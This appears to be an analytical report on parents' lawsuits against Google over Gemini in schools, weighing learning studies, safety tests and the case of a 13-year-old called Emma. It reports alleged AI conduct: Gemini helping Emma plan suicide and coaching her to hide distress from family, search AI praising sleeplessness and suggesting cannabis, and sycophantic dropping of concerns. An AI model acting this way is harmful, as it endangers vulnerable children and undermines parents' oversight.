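According to EconoTimes, the complaint also says that math, science and English scores fell in New York City, Boston and Denver after Google's AI was introduced or promoted in their schools. The Wall Street Journal had already reported declines in the same three cities. In *AI: The Missing ‘Tough Love’ in AI for Kids*, a blog post about the newspaper's investigation, Parekh (2026) writes that reading proficiency in grades three to eight fell by 6 points in New York City between 2025 and 2026. Scores fell in all three subjects in Boston and Denver, which had both promoted Gemini to teenagers.

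Neither account names the tests or says how far scores fell in Boston and Denver. The districts themselves warn against blaming any one tool.

New York State tests grades three to eight in reading each spring, so pupils sat the 2026 tests months before the August rollout. Gemini in Classroom, in the form the parents complain about, therefore cannot have lowered the scores behind the New York figure. AI summaries in Search might have contributed, as might the Gemini app in any school that allowed it, or another company's chatbot.

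The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. By the city's figures, 56.3% of these pupils were proficient in reading in 2025, up 7.2 points from 2024. A 6-point fall undoes most of that rise and leaves the city slightly above its 2024 level. Chatbots were already common when scores rose in 2025, so neither year's change is safe evidence of whether AI harms or helps reading. A one-year swing of this size can have other causes. For example, New York State had scheduled its switch to computer-based tests to reach all of these grades in 2026, and changing a test's format can move the scores.

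A before-and-after comparison cannot separate such causes. Suppose Denver's scores fell by 5 points in the year after it promoted Gemini, while scores in a similar district without Gemini fell by 4. Most of Denver's decline would then have happened anyway, and Gemini could account for about 1 point. If the other district's scores had held steady, the case against Gemini would be much stronger. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. To trust it, they would want several districts with Gemini and several without it, and earlier years in which the two groups' scores had moved together.

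Neither EconoTimes nor Parekh reports such a comparison. The wider trend suggests that other districts may well have declined too. On PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, American students posted some of their lowest scores ever in math and reading in 2025, yet they rose in the rankings because other countries did worse (Chalkbeat's *U.S. students score above average in reading* (2026)). Gemini's use in Boston and Denver cannot explain a decline across many countries. AI in general is not an obvious explanation for all of the decline either, since American scores on the main national test began to slip around 2013, long before pupils had chatbots.

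Comparing age groups within each district would be a better test. Boston and Denver promoted Gemini to teenagers, so if Gemini caused the decline, scores should have fallen further among teenagers than among younger children in the same city. Records of who used Gemini, and how often, would be more useful still, and Google and the districts presumably hold some of them. But heavy users might have been struggling before they turned to AI, so a researcher would also need their earlier scores.

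Mikel Rodriguez, a former Google research scientist, told the Journal that AI in schools was "an experiment on an entire generation on cognitive development, with no control group." Rodriguez was criticizing Google, but the lack of a control group is also the main weakness in the parents' use of the scores.

The Journal's stories about individual pupils are in some ways more informative than the district averages. A Pennsylvania eighth-grader who relied on Google's AI for algebra got mostly B's during the year and then failed the final. In Miami, A and B students in Advanced Placement art history, a college-level course, failed the exam and told their teacher they had used AI all year. A Virginia sophomore's grades fell to C's and recovered once she stopped using it. The newspaper chose these few cases, and they may not be typical. But in the first two, students got good grades during the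 year and then failed the exam, a pattern that one group of researchers has also found in an experiment.

### The experiment in a Turkish high school

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published in the journal PNAS. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part during their mathematics lessons. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised problems on it, and they sat an exam on the same material without books or AI.

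The researchers varied only the practice. They assigned classes at random to one of three conditions:

- Students in the control group practised with their notes and textbooks.
- A second group also had a plain chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT.
- A third group had a tutor version of the same chatbot. The researchers gave it the correct solution to each problem, along with advice from teachers on common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

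Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a model from OpenAI that came out in 2023.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, which had no AI, and those with the tutor version scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the tutor group did about as well as the control group.

These percentages are relative to the control group's marks. The table applies them to an invented control group average of 30 out of 100 on each part.

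| Group | Practice result | Exam result | Example practice mark | Example exam mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | Baseline | Baseline | 30 | 30 |
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | 44 | 25 |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same | 68 | 30 |

With the plain chatbot, students' average practice score goes up by 14 marks, but part of that score reflects the chatbot's work. When they no longer have it, they do worse than classmates who had struggled through the problems with a textbook. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would miss this and think the chatbot was working well.

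The chat records suggest that this happened because students with the plain version often just asked for the answer. The chatbot got the problems right only about half the time, so this was also an unreliable way to do the homework. Students with the plain version did not realize that they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

This experiment is the best evidence for the parents' account of how AI weakens learning. The researchers assigned classes at random, so weaker or lazier students could not choose to be in the chatbot group. The exam also measured what students could do by themselves, which is what the parents care about.

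The study does not support everything the complaint claims, though. The students took their exam immediately after practising, so the result shows that they learned less in those sessions, not that they lost skills they already had. Nothing in it suggests that the damage was irreparable. The study covers four lessons in one subject at one school, and a mathematics exam is weak evidence of whether a child can judge an argument or write one.

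The chatbot is also out of date. Gemini makes far fewer mistakes in school mathematics today than GPT-4 did in 2023. A pupil who copies from it would get even higher homework marks, which would make the problem harder for the teacher to spot. The effect on exams is less certain. A correct worked solution is better to learn from than a wrong one, if the pupil reads it, but pupils have less reason to check the work of a tool that is nearly always right.

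An experiment at the MIT Media Lab came closer to the parents' worry about critical thinking, but it involved adults. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble quoting from essays they had just written. These results fit the idea of offloading, but the sample was small, and weaker connectivity during a task does not measure lasting harm.

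### Trials in which AI helped

Google has some good evidence of its own. It developed LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained to teach, and tested it with Eedi, a British company that runs a mathematics website for schools. The LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) report the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*.

The trial involved 165 students at five secondary schools in the UK. Some got help from a human tutor in a chat window. Others got help from LearnLM, but a human tutor read each message before it went out and could rewrite it. The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed.

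After working with LearnLM, students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked with human tutors alone. This is encouraging because a human tutor is a much tougher comparison than a textbook.

However, the trial was small, and its authors call it exploratory. Google also helped to run it and has an interest in the outcome. A larger ​problem for Google's case is that a tutor checked LearnLM's messages before pupils saw them, and made more than a trivial change in about a quarter of cases. A pupil using Gemini on a Chromebook gets unedited answers. The trial shows that LearnLM can be a good assistant to a tutor, and suggests but does not prove that it would be a good tutor by itself.

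*Tutor CoPilot* (Rose Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger American trial in which tutors used AI but students did not. It covered 900 tutors and 1,800 K-12 students, and half the tutors could ask an assistant built on GPT-4 what to say next. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and students of the lower-rated tutors gained 9 points. Tutors with the assistant asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Little of this applies to the lawsuit, because the parents object to children using AI, not to adults consulting it.

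*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) at the World Bank, reports on a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. Secondary students used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, themselves to work on English while teachers guided the sessions. On a later test covering English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, students offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who were not, a gain that would move an average student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. The gain in English alone was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

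The programme used an ordinary commercial chatbot, so the result is evidence against any claim that such tools always harm learning. But the programme also gave students hours of additional English with a teacher in the room, while the control group got no extra lessons. Those hours would probably have produced some of the gain without any AI.

In all these trials, someone had planned how the AI would fit into the lesson, which is quite different from a 12-year-old using it alone for homework. This difference may help explain why individual trials can look promising while the evidence on classroom products remains thin.

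*AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026) covers a November 2026 review of research, which found that most AI tools do not help students learn and that many of those made for students have no strong evidence behind them. The benefits are clearer for teachers, who save time and get help with giving feedback. Students benefit most when they use AI to understand and practise concepts.

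A product without good evidence may be useless, mildly helpful or not properly tested, so the review does not show that most tools do harm. Still, a district might reasonably expect to see a benefit before giving a tool to every child, particularly when the same kind of tool did harm in the Turkish experiment.

Meltzer also reports that general-purpose chatbots sometimes do as well as those made for education. This is compatible with the Turkish results, where the tutor version was clearly safer, because that tutor had specific protections, including a correct solution for each problem and an instruction to withhold it. An educational label is a poor guide to whether pupils will do the thinking themselves, since a company can sell a product as educational without such protections, and a motivated pupil can use a general-purpose chatbot to practise.

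### What Google's researchers knew in 2024

In May 2024, well before Gemini reached most classrooms, more than 70 Google scientists published *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, a paper about an early version of LearnLM. They wrote that companies train general models to be helpful, and that this kind of helpfulness "may often be at odds with pedagogy and learning." Parekh quotes the paper at some length.

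The researchers warned that students would get direct answers instead of practising, and that seemingly expert answers could give them "an illusion of mastery." The Turkish students who did not realise how little they had learned are a fair example. The paper also discusses sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user, which makes an AI tutor slow to tell a child that an answer is wrong. A child who presses for the solution can also, on purpose or by accident, get the tutor to stop teaching well.

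Google's team tried to train these habits out of the model. One of the team's principles was that the tutor should not give away solutions too early. The training made the tutor better at spotting mistakes but slightly worse at praising pupils when they got something right.

A second Google report from the same year, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, listed "diminished intellectual engagement" among the risks that chatty, humanlike assistants pose to children.

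These papers help the parents because they make it harder for Google to say that nobody foresaw the objection. They are less useful as evidence that the harm has happened, because the researchers were identifying risks and proposing ways to reduce them, as researchers at a careful company should. For pupils, the important question is how much of that work went into the version of Gemini on their laptops.

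### How Guided Learning is meant to help

Google's main answer is Guided Learning, an optional mode that it added to the Gemini app in August 2025 and built on the LearnLM research. The mode breaks a problem into steps and asks the pupil questions, with diagrams, videos or short quizzes where they might help.

If a pupil asks for the volume of a cylinder, an ordinary chatbot multiplies the area of the base by the height and gives the result. In Guided Learning, Gemini might first ask what shape the base is, then how to find its area, and leave the multiplication to the pupil. If the pupil forgets to square the radius, Gemini should point towards the mistake and let the pupil correct it.

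Under the November policy, Guided Learning will become the default chatbot in Google Classroom and school Search. This is a concession to the parents' argument, because Google would have had little reason to replace the ordinary chatbot as the default if it had been good enough for homework.

Changing the default should help, since many pupils will use whatever opens first. It is harder to help pupils who are short of time and just want the answer. They can type "just tell me" several times, and the 2024 paper suggests that a model that tends to go along with users may eventually provide it. Much also depends on how easily pupils can leave the mode. Common Sense Media's testers got homework answers from Google's AI search features every time, and AI Overviews will remain in school Search. Pupils will not use the tutor much if a summary at the top of the search page already gives the answer.

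Google says its studies show that AI helps students when teachers lead the instruction, and it disputes some of the outside testing, according to Parekh. The claim about teacher-led instruction is plausible and fits the Nigerian trial, but it is narrower than Google's statement about the lawsuit, which said the company focuses on helping students build understanding and critical thinking. Much of the parents' concern is about homework, which students do without a teacher leading them.

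The Eedi trial lends some support to Guided Learning, because both draw on LearnLM. Google said in May 2025 that it had built LearnLM into Gemini 2.5, its main model at the time. But students in the Eedi trial had a human tutor checking the messages, and they could not switch to an ordinary chatbot. The version of Guided Learning for school Search was still a pilot in late November, so nobody can yet know how a year of using it affects test results.

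### How far the evidence reaches Gemini

None of the trials above tested Gemini in the form American pupils have had in Classroom since August. The Turkish experiment used an older model from another company, and Google's trial used LearnLM under supervision. Any judgment about Gemini therefore has to rely on results from similar tools.

A pupil who asks Gemini for an answer and gets one is using it much as students in Turkey used the plain GPT-4 chatbot. The two models differ in many ways, but the students in Turkey got lower exam marks because they skipped the practice, and pupils can do that with any chatbot that supplies the solution. Gemini therefore probably harms learning when children use it this way, and the parents' allegation is well supported to that extent. It is still unknown how often children use it this way and how much learning they lose over a school year.

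Guided tutoring looks more promising. In Turkey, a chatbot that withheld the answers avoided the harm, and LearnLM with a human tutor did better than human tutors alone. However, avoiding harm is a low standard for a product that takes up lesson time and money. The Turkish tutor version more than doubled students' practice marks, but they did no better on the exam than students who had used a textbook. Teachers had also given that tutor a correct solution and a list of common mistakes for every problem. Guided Learning may lack this help, because Gemini in Classroom can read the teacher's instructions, but those will not usually include such material.

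A useful trial would not be difficult to design. Schools could assign some classes to ordinary Gemini, some to Guided Learning and some to neither, then test them all without AI at the end of term. The trial would have to include younger children, because Google offers Gemini from kindergarten, while the pupils who got help from a chatbot in the Turkish, British and Nigerian trials were nearly all teenagers. A six-year-old learning to read has fewer skills to fall back on than a high-school student revising trigonometry, and could lose more by skipping the practice. The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles might also provide evidence, if the districts compare their results with those of similar cities that kept AI in classrooms. That comparison would be rough, because many of their pupils will keep using chatbots at home.

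## What emotional and safety harms do the parents allege?

The parents' most serious allegations concern children's lives and relationships. The complaint, as quoted by Claims Journal, says Google's AI products have "in real life" encouraged children to kill themselves, run away from home and cut themselves off from their parents. It also says the products have led children to replace human relationships with "synthetic relationships with Gemini."

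According to EconoTimes, the parents also say that Google's products may steer children to a chatbot for guidance, including psychotherapy, when they should turn to family, friends or health professionals. In the same report, the parents say Google does not make clear that its chatbots are not human, and that the chatbots lack safeguards for talk of suicide or self-harm.

No press account links any of these harms to the eight plaintiffs' children. The words "in real life" imply that the first group of allegations is about particular children, and the suicide allegation closely resembles a separate lawsuit by a North Carolina family. The EdTech Law Center represents both that family and the parents in Texas. News reports don't identify a child who ran away or broke with their parents because of Gemini. The other three allegations describe how the products behave with any child, so outside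 testers can check them.

### The North Carolina lawsuit

The North Carolina case is about a 13-year-old girl whom the court papers call Emma. Her parents filed it in a California state court on Monday 2 November 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), an AFP story. Some accounts date it to 4 November, when her lawyers announced it and the case moved to federal court, as Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports. The school issued her Chromebook, according to Bloomberg's November report, which ran as Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026), though Bloomberg's December story mentioned only "her Chromebook."

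EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) gives the family's account, which no court has tested. Emma was doing well at school, had no history of mental illness and did not seek out a chatbot. AI Mode appeared one day while she was using Google Search, and at first she mostly asked it about schoolwork, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Later she confided in it about her family, stress and self-harm. Her use became heavy in December 2025. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month, often late into the night, and at one point she asked how to stop.

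The lawsuit alleges that Gemini convinced Emma she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her on hiding her distress from her family. Her parents did not know that she could use Gemini on the school's laptop.

They found out because monitoring software from another company flagged a document in her school account. Her lawyers say the alert went to a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier but still received alerts because the software was misconfigured. The former counselor warned the family, and Emma's father stepped in that evening. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a blog post summarizing the complaint, instead says the alert let school staff intervene. It also quotes the complaint as saying Google's own products never issued "an alert of any kind."

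Emma's parents are suing under California's companion chatbot law and for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment and infliction of emotional distress. Unlike the parents in Texas, they want money as well as an injunction. Google says it is reviewing the claims and that it worked with medical professionals and academic experts on features that direct young users to urgent support and reliable resources.

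Emma's crisis began in the same month as her heavy use of Gemini, which supports the family's account but does not establish what caused the crisis. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because she is becoming depressed, and the chatbot may then make things worse. There should be a written record of what Gemini told her and when, which is much better evidence than a parent's memory.

Who can see that record is also in dispute. The lawyers say Google gives ordinary account holders complete transcripts of their AI conversations but withholds them for student accounts. However, Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (2026), a January review of the school version of the chatbot, reports that administrators can read transcripts through Google Vault, an archive for school accounts. Both could be true, because the review covered the Gemini app, while Emma used AI Mode in Search.

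The parents also accuse Google's leaders of releasing a new model, Gemini 3 Flash, in December 2025 despite knowing it was dangerous. Their lawyers cite KORA, a nonprofit research initiative, which gave the model failing marks on dozens of measures related to young people's mental health and passing marks on only three. These marks are evidence about the model, but they do not show what Google's leaders knew when they released it.

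All of this happened months before Google put Gemini in Classroom for pupils under 18 in August, so that rollout played no part in it. Blocking the Gemini app at school would not have protected Emma, because she reached the AI through Search. The Texas parents' demand that schools be able to turn off AI in Search would have applied to her situation.

### Common Sense Media's tests of AI in Search

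Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) offers the most detailed public evidence of how often Google's AI fails a child in trouble, which one family's experience cannot show. Berkeley Unplugged cited the July report when it asked for a moratorium. The researchers tested AI Overviews and AI Mode between 19 May and 1 July with SafeSearch on throughout, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old under a parent's control and for a 15-year-old without active supervision. The report combines the results for the two ages because they did not differ meaningfully.

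The researchers ran more than 2,600 searches and messages and checked more than 2,100 of the sources that Google's AI cited. Of the prompts, 652 dealt with mental health. From these, the researchers picked out 214 for AI Overviews and 214 for AI Mode that clearly called for a crisis hotline or a referral to medical help. AI Overviews gave one 58% of the time, missing about 90 prompts, and AI Mode gave one 77% of the time, missing about 50.

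The table shows how often the features gave a hotline or referral, by subject.

| Subject | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts that clearly needed a referral | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Mania | 11% | Not given |

Common Sense Media set its own minimum standard of 95%. A more lenient standard would change the grade but not the difference between the two features. AI Mode did better than AI Overviews on every subject for which the report gives both figures, and it met the standard on suicidal thoughts. This weakens the claim that Google's chatbots lack safeguards for talk of suicide, though the safeguards are weaker in AI Overviews, which pupils see without choosing to.

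Some replies encouraged risky behavior. When a tester boasted of three days without sleep, a possible sign of mania, AI Overviews replied "grindset locked in!" It also reassured a tester who described signs of an eating disorder. AI Mode advised a tester using the 15-year-old's account to save cannabis as a reward for finishing a test. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that closed in 2023. Only two of their 60 replies about substance use suggested talking to a trusted adult.

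The report also covers less urgent risks. Both features gave the child accounts instructions for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. They also gave materially different answers to 43% of the history questions that testers repeated. AI Mode, which the Los Angeles school district has blocked, was the feature that completed all 180 homework assignments, half in mathematics and half in the humanities.

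The July tests were mostly single searches or short conversations. Emma exchanged thousands of messages with an earlier version of AI Mode over several months. A feature that gives a hotline number in reply to 96% of suicidal statements can still do harm in a conversation that long, for instance by agreeing with a child's bleak account of herself, and the tests did not measure that kind of harm.

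### Google's answer to the tests

Google disputed the report as soon as it came out, saying that it could not replicate many of the results and that its own tests had produced better answers (Klein, 2026, *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search’s AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*). It also called the prompts "ambiguous and contrived" in a statement (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). Google said that assuming a user was having a mental health crisis could be harmful, and that it had consulted mental health experts on how to direct people to help.

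Google's objection that the prompts are ambiguous is fair for some of them. A teenager who types "I don't see the point in doing anything anymore" might be suicidal or might be fed up with revision. Common Sense Media replies that offering a hotline to someone who doesn't need it does no harm, but the two research reviews it cites are about asking people about suicide, not offering them a hotline. Still, an unneeded line of text with a phone number seems a minor drawback. The objection also doesn't apply to the explicit statements of intent, and AI Overviews missed 29% of those.

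Google's failure to replicate the results is harder to assess. The same search can produce different answers on different days, and Google told Common Sense Media before publication that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. Google could therefore have run the same searches honestly and got better replies. It has not published its own figures for children's accounts, so the two sets of results can't be compared.

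Common Sense Media has interests too. It campaigns on children's technology, and its AI institute takes money from industry, including from companies whose products it tests, though it says these funders have no control over its findings.

### Whether the findings apply to school accounts

The July tests used family accounts, so they are indirect evidence about school Chromebooks, where Google may apply other protections. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”* reports that AI Mode runs on the same Gemini models that Google age-restricts elsewhere.

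To protect minors in Search, Google turns on SafeSearch by default for signed-in users under 18, withholds a few experimental features and reminds teenagers more often that AI can make mistakes. SafeSearch filters explicit material, so it does little for a child in distress. Google also deactivated many of the testers' accounts for breaking its content rules, which suggests it notices some dangerous use, but losing an account is not much help to a child in a crisis.

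Google also told reporters that parents can turn Search off. They can do so on a family account, but the administrator controls that setting on a school account.

The Gemini app has stronger protections. It applies extra content filters to under-18 school accounts and can end a conversation it classes as unsafe and make the pupil start a new one. Common Sense Media tested this school version in its January review and rated it "High Risk," one step better than the "Unacceptable" rating for AI in Search.

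The reviewers found that Gemini recognized some clear signs of crisis in short chats but often lost track of them in longer ones. It correctly raised a concern about delusions but dropped the subject once the tester insisted that nothing was wrong. In one test, it responded well to a statement about self-harm but gave dangerous information in its next reply. Gemini also applied the same filters to every pupil on an under-18 account, from kindergartners to high school seniors.

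This report is closer to the parents' case than the July report because it tested what a school would give its pupils. However, it describes the mental health tests through examples rather than percentages. It also dates from January, so Google may have fixed some of the faults before the August rollout.

### Therapy, friendship and passing for human

The parents say Google's products steer children towards AI for therapy. The tests show only that the products allow such conversations, which pupils can have at any hour once a school turns Gemini on. Neither review found Gemini telling children to avoid a counselor. If the allegations about Emma are true, though, the chatbot took a therapist's place and did so harmfully, by diagnosing her and helping her hide her symptoms.

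In Pew's survey of American teenagers, 12% said they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The share who do so through a school account is probably smaller, but schools give the product to millions of students, so even a small share would be a lot of children.

Google's best evidence is on the allegation that children may mistake its chatbots for people. The school version of Gemini consistently told testers that it was a computer and not a friend, and refused romantic role-play. In response to about 500 prompts on attachment, loneliness and similar subjects, AI Overviews and AI Mode generally identified themselves as AI, turned down romance and encouraged lonely users to turn to other people. The July report counts this as a strength that some competing products lack.

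In one exception, when the 11-year-old's account started a game of "Never Have I Ever," AI Overviews generated responses as a player, including claims that it had had adult experiences. AI Mode's response to the same game stated that it was an AI.

A child can also become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is a machine. AI Mode told testers that it was "always available whenever you want to chat, vent, learn something new," and it routinely ended its answers with another question. After a tester disclosed a crisis, it did not regularly hand the conversation to a person. These behaviors make the allegation about replacing human relationships more plausible than the allegation about passing for human, but the tests did not follow real children to see whether they withdrew from friends or family.

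### California's companion chatbot law

Both lawsuits rely partly on California's companion chatbot law, which the state passed in 2025 as Senate Bill 243 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires the operator of a companion chatbot to:

- tell users that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could otherwise take it for a human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, including referrals to a crisis service for users who express such thoughts;
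- tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours during continuing use to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

People injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and damages. Google would find it hard to claim it doesn't know a pupil is a minor, since it treats users of school accounts as under 18 by default.

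It is harder to say whether a classroom assistant counts as a companion. The law covers AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information.

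Google could argue that Gemini in Classroom is a productivity tool, because it works from the teacher's materials and tells pupils it is not their friend. The word "only" in the definition is a problem for that argument, because a pupil can open the same chatbot and talk about loneliness all evening, and the definition depends on what the system can do, not on what the company sells it for.

Some of the products may fit the definition better than others. AI Overviews generates a separate reply to each search, so it hardly sustains a relationship with a user. AI Mode uses what a user said earlier in a session, and Emma allegedly returned to it for months. The Gemini app also holds long conversations and probably fits the definition at least as well as AI Mode. No court has ruled on this yet in either lawsuit.

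Even if the law applies, it requires a protocol, not a chatbot that identifies every child in crisis. Google could point to the hotlines that AI Mode gave in nearly all the tests about suicide. Emma's lawyers could ask whether those referrals and the three-hour reminders appeared during her late-night sessions.

The California law may also help only some of the families in the Texas case, because just one of the eight plaintiffs is from California. The others would have to persuade the court that the law protects children in other states because Google is based in California. Emma's family, from North Carolina, will presumably make the same argument.

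## How does Google gain from students' use of its products?

The parents write in their complaint that Google sees young Americans only as a "business opportunity" and one more market to dominate. If Google stood to gain from getting Gemini into classrooms quickly, that might explain why it offered a chatbot to kindergartners before anyone knew how years of use would affect them.

The parents and their lawyers describe several kinds of gain, and the evidence for them is uneven.

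| Claim | Evidence so far | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| Children who use Google at school become lifelong customers | Internal documents show this was a goal, but they predate Gemini | The documents misrepresent its work |
| Pupils' use of Gemini helps Google compete in AI | Inferred from Google's conduct | Its tools are for classroom learning |
| Google profits from student data | Google admits collecting data; the rest is alleged | It never uses the data for targeted advertising |
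| Dominance in schools lets Google impose its AI | Google announced the condition on Search; no court has ruled on it | Schools have more choice than before |

The parents object that Google put its own gain ahead of the children. Making money from schools is not improper in itself, since textbook publishers do it too.

### Children as future customers

The parents accuse Google of using a "gateway strategy" to introduce young people to AI, Rogelberg reports. The parents' lawyers say in their press release that Google went into education to "manipulate young minds" and turn children into lifelong customers.

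The best evidence for such a strategy comes from a different lawsuit, in which six school districts sued the owners of YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat over the harm to students and schools from compulsive social media use. Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief the districts' lawyers filed on 21 November 2025, quotes many internal Google documents. The press reported on the documents in January 2026.

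One Google presentation describes children as a "Massive Opportunity." It says that early use builds "brand trust and loyalty" over a lifetime, that the brand of laptop a child uses at school influences what that person buys later, and that "investing in schools helps onboard kids into Google's ecosystem." A second document mentions the chance to create a pipeline of future users. A third comes close to the complaint's wording, calling investment in young people a "business opportunity for YouTube," though it was referring to keeping the next generation of video creators.

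Google staff saw schools as a source of future customers and said so in writing. But the districts' lawyers chose these extracts to support their case, and employees who want money for a project have reason to play up its commercial value. The documents are also mainly about YouTube and Chromebooks. Tech Oversight's *YouTube* (2026), an advocacy group's guide to the exhibits, dates the "Massive Opportunity" presentation to January 2021, almost three years before Google launched Gemini. It is reasonable to infer that Google has the same motive for Gemini, but the inference could be wrong.

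Some of the quotations also look worse out of context. Tech Oversight highlights a comment about a product that "keeps a kid/teen for life" and takes it to mean that Google used schools to acquire customers. The commenter was summarizing a colleague's argument that "it's not just schools" and that children also need a "cool" product to stay. Tech Oversight then joins the comment to a passage about teenagers' wellbeing that seems to come from another document. Even so, the commenter assumed that keeping children for life was desirable.

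Google told NBC News in January 2026 that the documents mischaracterized its work, and that YouTube does not market directly to schools and had responded to demand from teachers. The claim about marketing is hard to reconcile with a presentation by Google's "K-12 Sales Team," which saw itself as a bridge to "all of Google," including YouTube. The claim may be literally true if the sales team worked for Google and not for YouTube, but a school would hardly notice the difference.

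In its *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California has since denied the companies' request to throw out one school district's claims before trial. The judge found that a jury could reasonably side with the school district, but did not rule on what Google's documents mean.

### What Google did when schools blocked YouTube

An earlier episode shows how Google staff reacted when schools refused one of its products. In June 2012, YouTube's education team noted that more than 70% of American schools blocked the site. The team put the number of blocked views at 8,300 a day in each of 14,000 school districts, and worked this out as 42 billion lost views a year. (The sum assumes that pupils go to school 365 days a year. With a school year of about 180 days, it comes to 21 billion.)

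The team's "Ideal Solution" was a new web domain. Tech Oversight calls this a plan to get around schools' firewalls. It may have been, but a separate domain could also have let schools allow educational videos while still blocking the rest of YouTube. Google was already trying something similar with YouTube for Schools, a selection of approved videos that only 4% of districts had adopted by 2012.

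Other documents in the districts' brief are more openly commercial. One describes a future in which schools shift their budgets "from Textbooks to YouTube subscriptions." A 2015 memo raised the concern that people watched 80 million fewer hours of YouTube on a Thursday than on a Saturday, and identified the school day as an opportunity. YouTube had no data showing that pupils who used it got better grades, according to testimony cited in the brief. Google seems to have done more to test its AI tutor, including the trial with Eedi, than it did to test YouTube.

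Google also paid for access to organisations that parents trust. YouTube had a paid partnership with the National PTA, the federation of parent-teacher associations, whose newsletter carried an article about YouTube's principles for young users. A Google employee put the word "editorial" in quotation marks when describing the article internally.

Common Sense Media, whose tests of Gemini are among the parents' best evidence, had deals with Google too. In December 2022, it joined a Supreme Court brief opposing Google. After the brief and a later report on teenagers and pornography, Google staff summarised the two organisations' business dealings and asked for a meeting. In their talking points, they mentioned "hesitation around the scale, fit, and cost" of Common Sense Media's products. The districts' lawyers treat this as a veiled threat. If it was one, any effect did not last, since Common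 Sense Media judged Google's AI harshly this year.

### Whether early use creates loyal customers

Using a company's products in school does not necessarily make students lifelong customers, though Google believes it does. Apple supplied many of the computers in American classrooms in the 1980s, yet most of the children who learned on them grew up to use Windows.

Chromebooks are a mixed example. By 2017 they made up more than half of the devices in American schools, and last year education still accounted for 60% of the worldwide Chromebook market, according to figures Rogelberg cites. If many former pupils were buying their own Chromebooks, education's share would probably be smaller by now.

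Google's online services may be easier for students to keep using. They are free, they work on any laptop, and Google lets students copy their school email and files to a personal account when they leave. The presentation made a similar point: "Even without Google hardware, kids are still using Google services." Gemini is one of these services, so a student who has spent years asking it for help could keep using it at college without buying anything, although switching to ChatGPT takes only a minute.

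### Pupils and the AI race

Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, says in the lawyers' press release that Google saw classrooms as "the perfect place to win the AI race." The release also accuses Google of ignoring safety warnings in order to catch up with OpenAI.

Pupils could help Google compete. They add to the number of people using Gemini, which matters to investors and to software companies deciding which AI to build on. Their mistakes and complaints show Google what to fix. Schools may also pay for extra features. *Gemini goes to school*, a note from the market research firm EMARKETER, reports that schools get the basic Gemini features free and can buy expanded ones as add-ons.

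Answering pupils' questions costs Google money, so offering a free chatbot to millions of children makes most commercial sense if the company expects some return later. Google also has little competition for the youngest users, because its rivals set stricter age limits. This fits the parents' account, but it also fits a company that expects to profit from a product it believes helps children learn.

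None of the published documents shows why Google turned on Gemini in Classroom for younger pupils in August 2026. Plans with targets for the number of pupils using Gemini, or comparisons with ChatGPT's share of teenagers, would be much stronger evidence of Google's motive than anything public so far. The older documents became public because the school districts sued, and the parents' lawyers could ask for similar ones if their case reaches discovery.

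### What Google collects and what it promises

The parents say that Google's position in schools gives it "sweeping access" to students' personal information. Google agrees that it collects data through its education products, which need some data to work. Google Docs has to store students' essays, for example, and Classroom has to record who handed them in. GovTech's *California Parents Sue Google, Alleging It Tracks Students* lists data that another group of parents say Google collects, including pupils' names, locations and email addresses, what they have viewed online, whom they have communicated with and what they have written.

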